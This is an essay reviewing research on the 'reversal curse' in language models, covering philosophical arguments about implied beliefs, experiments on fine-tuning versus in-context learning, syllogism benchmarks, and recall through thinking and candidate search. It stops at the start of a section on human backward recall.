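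Lukas Berglund and Owain Evans both replied to the commenter. Berglund agreed that two-way relations might not be worth learning, but pointed out that a one-way relation still shows that two things are connected. "A mothered B" does not entail "B mothered A", but it does make "B knows A", "B likes A" and "B is related to A" more likely. A model would therefore benefit from some association leading from B back to A even if it never reversed a relation. This seems right, and it weakens the point that many relations don't reverse. The fine-tuned models lacked even this looser association, as far as the tests could detect, because the description made them no more likely to produce the right name.

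Evans accepted that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders, and that tests written by people will mostly cover such facts. But someone who uses a model for original research may need a fact that appears in few texts because it is new, underrated or misunderstood. Suppose the only two papers on a compound report that it blocks a certain enzyme, and both mention the compound first. A researcher looking for something that blocks the enzyme will start with the enzyme, which reverses the order in the papers.

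Evans's reply gets around the dilemma, because a question can matter a great deal the first time anyone asks it, when it cannot yet be in the training text. The commenter seems right about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but the value of the ideal depends on what people will want from a model, and it is worth quite a lot if they use the model to find things out.

### Clutter avoidance

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether people are irrational if they don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Gilbert Harman (1984) argued that they aren't. He thought that reasoning is a way of revising beliefs, while rules of logic only specify what follows from what. Someone who sees that their beliefs imply something absurd may do better to give up one of those beliefs. Even a harmless conclusion may not be worth adding. "The mind is finite," he wrote, and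 people who filled their memories with the consequences of their beliefs would have no room for anything else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* illustrates this with a person who believes "I am wearing blue socks". It follows that "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", but nobody should spend time and memory working that out. Harman later called this principle clutter avoidance.

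The principle appears to excuse the models, because a learner with limited capacity that has stored "Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" might reasonably not store the same fact in reverse.

But Harman meant the principle to apply only to explicit beliefs. He thought that people also implicitly believe whatever their explicit beliefs obviously imply. Hardly anyone has considered whether 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, yet everyone who can add believes it in this sense, and the belief takes up no space in memory. For a person who knows the sentence about Hawthorne, its reversal is surely an implicit belief too. The person can reasonably leave it unstored, partly because they can come up with it whenever they need it, which the models could not do.

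In *In Defense of Clutter*, Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) describe a case in which you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbor will take an umbrella to work. You don't care whether your neighbor takes an umbrella, so you don't need to form a belief about it. But if the question crosses your mind anyway, you can easily see that the answer is yes, and nobody could fairly criticize you for drawing that conclusion. They think that a rule against clutter, if there is one, governs which questions to take up, and not how to answer one that has already come up.

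Balcerak Jackson and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample from the philosopher Jane Friedman. Someone counting the windows of the Chrysler Building under time pressure could form many well-supported beliefs about the people leaving Grand Central Station, but shouldn't, because they would lose count. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that the mistake may lie in wondering about those people in the first place, since the distraction has already happened by the time the person reaches an answer.

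Clutter avoidance is a better excuse for a model's not storing the reverse than for its failing to infer it when asked. A researcher who asks "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" has already raised the question, and the model has no other task.

Some philosophers have answered Harman with weaker rules that link logic to belief. Under one rule listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people only have a reason not to disbelieve what follows from their beliefs. A model with no opinion about the composer would satisfy this rule. But the fine-tuned models probably named somebody else, which implies that Hawthorne is not the composer. If these models have beliefs at all, that seems to break even this rule, although a forced guess is not quite the same as disbelief.

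The person with the dog can see the answer easily because the beliefs about rain and the neighbor are both at hand, whereas a model asked about *Abyssal Melodies* first has to recall the sentence about Hawthorne. A learner that saves space by not working out conclusions in advance needs a good way to recall what it has learned.

### Learning things before they are useful

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that current models lack such a way back. The title comes from experiments in the 1920s and later, in which rats learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but rushed to the right places when the experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty.

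To test whether models can do this with reversed facts, Lampinen and colleagues gave them much more help than GPT-3 had in the Hawthorne experiment. They invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The training data contained all 20,000 resulting forward facts and the reverses of all but 200. About one document in eight stated a fact in both orders, side by side.

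The data gives a learner very strong evidence that facts can be reversed, since every relation in it reverses and 99% of the facts appear in both directions. A model trained from scratch on this data could answer forward questions about the remaining 200 facts, and it could reverse a fact when that fact was in its context. But its accuracy on reverse questions about those 200 facts was close to zero.

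This makes it hard to blame the failure on ambiguity or a shortage of examples. Allen-Zhu and Li had found much the same with their invented biographies. By the meta-learning standard, these models are poor learners. The result shows that plentiful examples of reversal are not enough by themselves, but it isn't a general law, since Kim and colleagues' models did learn to supply missing directions.

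A second experiment suggests the problem is wider than word order. Lampinen and colleagues trained models on 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols. For some codebooks, they left certain pairs out of all the practice messages, so the models saw those pairs only in the codebook's own list. The models could recite the list, and they could encode messages with those pairs when the list was in context, but not from memory. The task required no reversal, since the list and the messages both go from input to output. The models had learned each pair in a form they could use only to recite the list.

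One exception was a more natural dataset about categories and their properties, where even the ordinary models did fairly well on reversals when similar things had similar properties. If every other bird in the data has wings, a model can guess that eagles do too, but it can't use similarity this way for Hawthorne's music. Accuracy dropped when the researchers chose questions and wrong answers that made such guesses less useful, so some apparent successes at reversal may be good guesses from similarity.

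Their proposed remedy is to let a model look up its past experiences. Before the model answers, the system places a relevant training document in its context, mixed with some irrelevant ones. With this help, the model answered the missing reversals very well. Models given only irrelevant documents still failed, as did models trained on larger batches of text without lookup.

This is roughly how a learner could follow Harman's advice. If the learner can return to the original sentence, nobody has to guess which consequences people will ask about. Someone would have to guess if the alternative were to work out reversals and other consequences during training and add them to the data.

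However, Lampinen and colleagues call their lookup an oracle because it always supplies a relevant document. They deliberately did not address how to find that document among everything a model has read, and they point out that people often fail at this too. In the Hawthorne example, finding it might not be very hard, because an ordinary text search for "Abyssal Melodies" would find the sentence whether the title came at the start or the end. It would be harder if the question described the music without naming it.

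Finding the document is also not enough. When the researchers removed the training documents that stated a fact in both orders side by side, accuracy on the missing reversals fell to around 12%, even though the model still had the relevant sentence in its context. The model apparently hadn't practiced enough at reversing what it read.

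## Can a model reverse a statement it is reading?

Looking up the right sentence helps only if a model can reverse it once it is in the prompt. An appendix to *The Reversal Curse* tests whether GPT-3 can do this. After three worked examples, the researchers gave the model a statement about an invented person and asked for it in the other order. For Hawthorne, the prompt would contain the statement that he is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, a question asking who the composer is, and the start of the answer, "The person you are asking for is".

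"The Reversal Curse" tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, in both directions with the facts in the prompt. The smallest model scored 96.67% (29 of 30 facts) in one direction, and every other score was 100%. When the models had to recall facts from fine-tuning instead, they almost never answered a reverse question correctly.

The result rules out the explanation that the reversal curse occurs because the models have no way of getting from "A is B" to "B is A". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, nonetheless classifies the reversal curse as a failure of logic in natural language, along with weaknesses in syllogisms and converse relations. That grouping hides the fact that a syllogism problem gives the model its premises, while "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" leaves the premise out.

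But the test was easy, because a model could pass it by copying the name from the latest statement, regardless of how the name and the description are related. Given "Uriah Hawthorne is an admirer of the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", a model that copies would still answer "Uriah Hawthorne", which would be wrong. The experiment included no statements like this, so a perfect score doesn't show that GPT-3's answers depended on whether the reversal was valid.

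### The same facts, read or learned

A single statement also contains much less information than a whole training set. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on collections of facts and, separately, put the same collections in its prompt. For the largest collections, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and the model got worse at using them as the prompt grew.

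One collection was Berglund and colleagues' data on invented celebrities. The test gave a description and compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The model was almost always right when the data was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to produce during training, regardless of the description, which is probably also why GPT-3 did worse than chance.

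The model reading the data had to find one relevant sentence among many, which made its task harder than the GPT-3 test. But after finding that sentence, it could still have answered by copying the name.

Copying works less well on another of their datasets, which contains a hundred comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp", so repeating the word "more" gives the wrong answer. Reading the facts still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

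When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context fell considerably on that dataset too, even though copying would still have worked. The unfamiliar words are probably at least part of the problem, so the drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the model had been relying on copying.

Putting facts in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning on them. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, did worse on syllogisms with a large collection of facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the same collection. The smallest GPT-3 could reverse a single sentence, but using a long prompt well seems to take a more capable model.

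### Training on inferences made while reading

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to make inferences in context to improve what it learned from fine-tuning. They prompted a model to write out what followed from the training text, and fine-tuned on the original text together with these inferences. One prompt had the model work through the text sentence by sentence, with examples such as inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". Another gave it the whole collection of documents and asked what followed from one of them in light of the rest.

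On the celebrity data, the added inferences raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to about the level the model reached by reading. On the nonsense comparisons, they helped more than reading did.

Here a model infers the reverse from the meaning of the sentence, whereas mechanical reversal uses a program to turn every passage around, whether or not the result follows from the original. The model makes this inference before the second round of training, because someone asked for it. Fine-tuning then stores the reversed sentence but still doesn't produce the reverse by itself.

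In a larger dataset about categories and their properties, the added inferences helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that if a document has already stated a fact, the model can predict a rewording from the earlier text, so it learns less from the rewording.

### Copying or inference?

In the online discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper, Nanda described how a model might reverse a statement in its prompt. If the prompt says that Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and then begins a sentence about whose mother she is, the model could attend to the subject of the first sentence and copy it to the output. The same procedure works for any name in that position, so the name behaves like a variable. Nanda thought models had nothing comparable when they recall a fact from their weights.

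Marcus called the success in context "matching a template". He objected that a model that gets an abstraction right in one setting should be able to apply it in another, and that users shouldn't have to include the fact in the question to get the answer. A model that thinks before it answers can sometimes supply the fact itself, but only if it can recall it.

Nanda's account of the mechanism may well be right, and Marcus's description fits it, but a model that works this way could still be making an inference. The logical rule for going from "a = b" to "b = a" is itself a template, and a person who applies it correctly is reasoning, even though they are only copying symbols into new places.

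To tell reasoning from word-swapping, we need to check whether the model reverses statements only when the reversal is valid. A model that reasons will reverse "Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" but won't turn "all men are animals" into "all animals are men", which is invalid under Aristotle's rules. A model that just swaps the words on either side of the verb will do both.

The skill also seems to depend on practice. In their work on latent learning, Lampinen and colleagues removed the training documents that let a model practice using a codebook within a single text. Without them, the model encoded only about 6% of the test messages correctly, even with the right codebook in its prompt. The need for practice doesn't count against calling the skill reasoning, since people also have to learn logic.

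### Do models reverse too much?

Ando and Mineshima (2026), in *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?*, tested for conversion errors directly. They gave two models 285 syllogisms and asked whether the premises entailed the conclusion, contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral"). In some neutral problems, the conclusion would follow if one premise were wrongly reversed. For example, "All B are A" and "No B are C" do not entail "No C are A", but they would if the first premise were "All A are B".

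Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2% on these conversion problems and 84.6% on all the others. GPT-4o-mini did worse on the conversion problems, scoring 52.6% compared with 69.9% on the others. Ando and Mineshima conclude that the models often make systematic conversion errors.

That comparison is misleading because every conversion problem is neutral, and both models did badly on neutral problems in general. The published percentages imply that there were only 19 conversion problems and also allow a better comparison.

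| Type of problem | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, conversion | 19 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| Neutral, other | 76 | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Entailment or contradiction | 190 | 95.3% | 90.5% |

Both models did better on the conversion problems than on other neutral ones. Their main weakness was that they too rarely answered that nothing followed, and there is little sign that being able to reverse a premise made this worse. With 19 problems, a single answer changes the score by about five percentage points, so the comparison can't support a much stronger conclusion. It is also limited to two models from 2024.

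Stronger models very rarely make the mistake of treating "all A are B" as "all B are A". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense words. One invalid syllogism concludes that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. A model could easily accept it, because the conclusion is true and would follow if the first premise were reversed to "everything that needs water is a flower".

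Each model made 1,920 judgments about whether an argument was valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct 99.6% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly as accurate. All three accepted almost no invalid arguments and about 99% of the valid ones. The acceptance rate for valid arguments matters because a model could avoid every conversion error by rejecting every argument.

Other models accepted invalid arguments or rejected valid ones. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the valid arguments but also, judging from its published scores, about 54% of the invalid ones. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next 80B accepted hardly any invalid arguments but only 43% of the valid ones. Poddar and colleagues didn't report conversion errors separately, but a model that scored above 99% can have made very few of them.

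Conditionals allow a similar mistake, called affirming the consequent, which amounts to reading "if A then B" as "if B then A".

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) included fifty sets of questions about conditional fallacies. Each set asked one question in five ways, and a model passed only if it got all five right. GPT-5.4 passed 84% of these sets without thinking and 98% with it. Double negatives in the rewordings, rather than the fallacies, may have caused some of the failures without thinking, since GPT-5.4 passed only half of the sets designed to test nested negation.

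Thinking also lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate on sets of questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen see this as excessive caution.

Another possibility is that the model was applying a stricter logic than the answer key. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 traditional forms of syllogism, nine of which are valid only if the things they mention exist. GPT-5 accepted every example of the other fifteen forms and rejected every example of these nine. A model that applies this standard won't infer "some A are B" from "all A are B" unless it is also given that As exist. If Gu and Chen assumed existence in their answer key, some of GPT-5.4's refusals were defensible.

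Gemini 3 Pro, another strong model, was less consistent. In English, it agreed with the modern rules either 99% or 64% of the time, depending on whether the subject of the conclusion exists. A model applying one fixed rule about form would not change its verdicts in this way.

These results suggest that the best recent models do more than swap the two sides of a sentence. They don't show whether GPT-3 did the same in 2023, because it was tested only on statements that could be reversed.

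### Looking inside the model

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that its judgments of validity depend on. Each argument they used had a rule of the form "if A then B", a second premise that affirmed or denied A or B, and a conclusion. In one example, the rule is that if a desk is cool, it is pink. The second premise is that the desk is pink, and the conclusion is that it is cool. The models had to answer immediately, with 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.

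To produce these answers, a model has to combine which part of the rule the second premise mentions with whether the premise affirms or denies that part. Neither is enough alone, because the argument is valid if the premise affirms A or denies B, and invalid if it denies A or affirms B. Copying from the premises can't produce these answers either.

At each layer, Qwen3-8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the fewest directions in that space that would preserve the model's answers when they replaced everything else with an average. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of 36, and in Gemma-4-12B, one was enough at layer 21 of 48.

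Removing only these directions reduced accuracy on the logic task to about chance, but the models could still multiply and answer general-knowledge questions fairly well. Some of those questions also had 1 and 2 as the possible answers, so the directions weren't just how the models chose between two labels. The directions also worked for arguments with nonsense words and for kinds of phrasing that the search hadn't used.

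This is good evidence that the models' judgments depend on an argument's form as well as its wording, but weaker evidence about how they reach those judgments. The directions appear at around the depth where Kean and Boix-Adsera could first read an argument's validity from the model's activity, so they may encode a judgment that earlier layers have already computed. If so, removing the directions would ruin the answers as much as removing the reasoning would.

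## Is the reverse fact missing, or stored and hard to reach?

When a model answers from memory, a fact it never stored and a fact it can't reach lead to the same wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to tell the two cases apart.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The thirteen models tested were from 2025 and ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 models to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, for a total of more than four million answers.

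One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money appears before Paterson in the article, so the answer to a forward question is Paterson and the answer to a reverse question is Love and Money.

To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to just before Paterson's name. The model had to continue the text in one task and answer a question about the bassist in another. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. The researchers turned thinking off for this test because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. A model counted as knowing the fact if, without the article, it answered each of four questions, two forward and two reverse, correctly more than half the time.

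The table divides the encoded facts by whether the model also knew them. All figures are percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
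| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking. Larger models encode many more facts but can't recall all of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from about 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

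Reverse questions accounted for a good part of the models' failures on facts they had encoded. GPT-5 answered both forward questions correctly for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions correctly for 74%. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions.

GPT-5's 74% is far above the near-zero scores on invented people, probably because other texts present the facts in a different order from the Wikipedia article. A profile of Paterson, for example, would name him before the band. Reverse questions also tend to contain extra clues, because the researchers wanted each to have only one correct answer. The question about Paterson's band mentions the three musicians from Friends Again. WikiProfile therefore measures how well models answer reverse questions about facts they may well have seen in both orders, rather than whether they can reverse a fact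 they saw in only one.

The encoding test has the same answers as the forward questions, so limiting the comparison to encoded facts could make forward questions seem easier than they are. Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all the facts, and the gap remained. It also remained when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

### Recognizing an answer

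When the researchers offered four possible answers, reverse questions became easier than forward ones for nine of the thirteen models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from Paterson to the band should do poorly in any format. Since the models could pick out the right band, the researchers conclude that the models have the link but fail to recall it.

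This doesn't follow, because the options give the model another way to answer. The reverse question about Paterson lists Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can recall Paterson when given Love and Money, but not the reverse, can try each band and choose the one that prompts it to recall him.

Probability theory shows why forward knowledge is enough. If the options A₁ to A₄ are equally likely at first and B is the clue, then

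P(Aᵢ | B) = P(B | Aᵢ) / [P(B | A₁) + P(B | A₂) + P(B | A₃) + P(B | A₄)].

The right side of the formula uses only forward probabilities, from a band to its bassist. Suppose the model gives Paterson a 50% chance of being the bassist of Love and Money and a 0.1% chance for each of the other three bands. The formula then gives Love and Money a probability of 0.5 / 0.503, or 99.4%. Next-token training doesn't make a model do this calculation when it sees only Paterson's name, but when the prompt lists the four bands, the model can look up the bassist of each.

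Forward checking uses the same stored fact in both directions, which also explains why reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in this format. For the forward question, the model looks up Love and Money and finds Paterson among the options. For the reverse question, it looks up the bands in the options and matches one to Paterson, who is named in the question.

The encoding test can't show whether the reverse fact is stored, because it only runs forward. The text already contains the band's name, and the model has to supply Paterson. Calderon and colleagues left out a reverse version because the article's text would often have revealed the answer. Their "lost keys" are therefore facts that a model can produce in one direction, and some of them may not be stored in the other direction at all.

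### The same test with invented people

In an earlier paper, *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on text about the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' study. The text always put the name first for some people and the description first for others. The researchers then asked each model open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The wrong options came from the same group of people as the right one, so a model couldn't reject them for being unfamiliar.

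The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The scores for open questions measure how many words from the right answer appeared in the response.

| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: give the description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Reverse: give the name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
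| Description first | Forward: give the name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse: give the description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

When the name came first in training, the models did about as well on reverse multiple-choice questions as on forward ones, as they did on WikiProfile. But when the description came first, they scored close to chance in both directions. The third row is especially odd because these models could usually name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* when asked directly, yet chose roughly at random when his name was one of four options.

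Lin and colleagues think this happens because the models start from names. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name between 71% and 100% of the time. Starting from a name works if the model has learned to go from names to descriptions. A model that has only learned to go from descriptions to names has little to recall and may make something up. In one case, the training text described the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* and then named him as Uriah Hawthorne. The model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, and chose Pendleton.

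Measurements inside two Llama 2 models support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of a question affected the model's choice. From the middle layers onward, names had more effect than descriptions, whether the names appeared in the question or among the options. The models on WikiProfile had to choose without writing anything first, and these measurements suggest that a model may be able to check names internally as it reads them.

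This behavior was hard to train away. Models trained on sentences that put the description first still did no better than chance after twenty passes through the data instead of three. Training them on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved their answers about those people but not about the original ones.

This experiment can separate explanations that WikiProfile can't. If training had built a two-way association between Hawthorne and his music, the models should have recognized the right answer whichever came first. A simpler explanation, that they pick whichever option appeared alongside the clue in training, predicts the same result, since names and descriptions appeared together in both groups. Only the models' reliance on going from a name to a description explains the difference.

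Lin and colleagues concluded from models' success on name-first facts that models can understand the equivalence between A and B in their training text, and they called the reversal curse a problem of backward recall. But a model could get those answers right by recalling each person's description and comparing it with the one in the question, without having stored a link from the description to the name.

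Multiple choice can also understate what a model knows. The description-first models' answers to the open questions show that they had learned to go from the music to Hawthorne, but their multiple-choice answers did not reflect this. Whether a model recognizes the right answer is therefore a poor test of what it has stored.

GPT-5 may recognize answers in some other way. Lin and colleagues' models were much weaker, and nobody controlled the order in which GPT-5 learned about Love and Money.

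### Why the right name was no more probable

Forward checking also resolves an apparent conflict between Lin and colleagues' results and Berglund and colleagues' finding that a description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues' prompt contained only the description, so the model had no name to start from. Lin and colleagues included the right name in the prompt, so the model could look up what it had learned about that name.

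Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemini model also did badly when they compared the probabilities it assigned to four names without listing the names in the prompt. A small set of candidates apparently helps little unless the candidates are in the prompt.

A low probability doesn't prove that the reverse fact wasn't stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, cite earlier work in which models had encoded facts that they failed to produce even after a very large number of attempts. But for the invented people, the main reason to believe the reverse fact was stored was that models could recognize the right name, and forward checking explains that without a stored reverse fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even models that can answer in both directions seem to store each direction separately.

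The model in the Hawthorne case is therefore best described as having stored the forward fact but not the reverse one. Some facts from Wikipedia probably have a weak reverse entry because few texts used that order, and others probably have none. WikiProfile doesn't show how many facts belong to each group.

### Finding an answer by listing candidates

A model that can check names someone else supplies can also supply them itself. In the online discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, a commenter asked GPT-4 for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and told it to list some celebrities and their mothers if it didn't know. This usually led to the right answer.

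Each line of such a list goes from a celebrity to their mother, the direction in which GPT-4 can recall the fact. Once it has written that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the fact is in context, and reversing it is easy. The prompt also included the hint that the son was famous. The commenter thought a more capable model could learn to search like this without the hint.

A model can also use numbered text to turn a reverse question into forward steps. Allen-Zhu and Li give an example of GPT-4 using chain of thought for inverse search in the Bible. Numbered verses make this much easier than in a novel, because a model can find the verse before a given one by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. The sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* are not numbered, which may help explain why GPT-4 was so bad at giving the sentence before a given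 one.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested search on the fictional people invented by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about 120 of these people. For sixty of them, the name always came before the description. They also trained the model to produce names from the set at random, so that the right name had some chance of coming up.

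Next, they fine-tuned the model on a few examples of thinking in which it proposes people and checks what it remembers about each. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on reverse questions about thirty of the sixty people, and kept the other thirty for the test.

Without thinking, the fine-tuned model failed even with sixteen attempts at each question. With thinking, it found some of the names. Its accuracy was low on a single attempt and rose with more attempts, but stayed below that of a model with the facts in its prompt.

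In one successful case, the model was asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through more than twenty people, recalling, for example, that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and that Uriah Hawthorne composed an underwater symphony. When it reached Dominic Mullins, it recalled that he was the diver and gave his name. It produced names until one had the right description, so it never had to go from the description to a name.

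Another of their datasets covers invented categories. Suppose a model has learned that dogs are mammals and is asked what mammals include. On questions like this, thinking improved answers a lot when other facts also led from mammals to dogs, since the model can combine those facts while it thinks. It helped much less when the only relevant fact ran from dogs to mammals. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that thinking doesn't let a model invert a fact directly.

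### When there are too many candidates

Search can fail because the model never produces the right name. Tom Cruise is likely to appear early in any list of celebrities, but an obscure chemist would be much harder to find from their mother's name, since GPT-4 could list thousands of chemists without reaching the right one. Chaudhry and colleagues had to train their model to produce the invented names before it could search for them.

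It can also fail because the checks are unreliable. In the search for the diver, the model named two people as the archaeologist who unearthed the city of Zanaris, and two as the author of the same mystery series. Each description in the data is supposed to fit only one person, so at least one name in each pair was wrong. The examples of thinking had included deliberate mistakes followed by corrections, which may have encouraged such errors, but the model didn't correct these. If it had made the same kind of mistake about the Kraken, it could have stopped at the wrong person.

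A simple calculation shows why longer lists make this worse. Suppose a model checks N candidates in random order and stops at the first that seems to match. It recognizes the right one with probability r and wrongly accepts any other with probability f. Its chance of giving the right answer is

r × [1 − (1 − f)ᴺ] / (N × f).

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the results are:

| Candidates | Chance of the right answer |
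|---|---|
| 4 | 89% |
| 120 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% |

These assumptions are generous, because they have the model making a false match only once in a hundred checks and never stopping early. Search is still almost useless with thousands of candidates, since the model will probably accept a wrong one before it reaches the right one. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem by cutting the list to four, and a hint such as "famous celebrities" helps by shortening the list too.

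A commenter in the 2023 discussion compared the difficulty to that of inverting certain functions used in cryptography. Computing the output from the input is quick, but recovering the input from the output may require trying a huge number of inputs. Similarly, a model that has learned only forward facts can look up Tom Cruise's mother in one step, but may need hundreds of steps to find her son from her name.

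Models also don't always search their stored knowledge as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, gave four reasoning models trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction helped the models recall facts, although models trained to reason don't need it for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions also improved their recall. GPT-4's success after a hint about celebrities fits this, since it had the necessary facts but didn't search for them unprompted.

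### What thinking recovers

On WikiProfile, thinking let models trained to think recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored. That is probably right, but checking candidate names one by one also requires the forward fact, so the result would look the same if the model had no reverse entry and found the band that way.

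Thinking also raised GPT-5's score on reverse questions by 19 percentage points and its score on forward questions by 12, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Without thinking, GPT-5 had failed 26% of the reverse questions and about 17% of the forward ones. Thinking fixed roughly seven in ten failures of each kind, so the larger gain on reverse questions does not show a special benefit for reversal.

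This result is some evidence for Calderon and colleagues' view. If most of the reverse failures required a long search, we would expect thinking to fix fewer of them than of the forward failures. But the result could also mean that searching is easy on WikiProfile, where a question about Paterson's band comes with a clue about Friends Again.

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when it doesn't involve searching through candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation before it answers.

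Related facts help too. With thinking turned off, Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave it the facts from its own list, except for the one that revealed the answer. Gemini still answered correctly, but when given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The earlier kings in the sequence seem to have helped Gemini recall the next one.

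Gekhman and colleagues also found that the model often lists possible answers while thinking, so some of the improvement may come from checking them. But they didn't study reverse questions separately, and neither they nor Calderon and colleagues counted how often a model found a reverse answer by checking names in the forward direction.

A model that recalls false facts while thinking is more likely to answer incorrectly. On the first set of questions, Gemini was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its thinking were correct and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

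Researchers could test whether a model stores the reverse fact by editing only the forward fact, so that the model names a different bassist for Love and Money, and then repeating the multiple-choice question about Paterson. A model that answers by checking the forward fact should stop choosing Love and Money, while one that stores a separate link from Paterson to the band could still choose it.

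## Do people reverse what they learn?

Berglund and colleagues open *The Reversal Curse* by claiming that someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman to travel to space was. They offer no evidence for this there, and they mostly leave whether people have some form of the reversal curse to future work. In the 2023 discussion, one of the researchers drew a weaker contrast between people and models, writing that people "also seem to suffer the Reversal Curse" but that it matters less for them because of how they learn facts.

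Psychologists have studied backward recall since the nineteenth century, and their results depend a lot on what people are trying to remember.

### Lists

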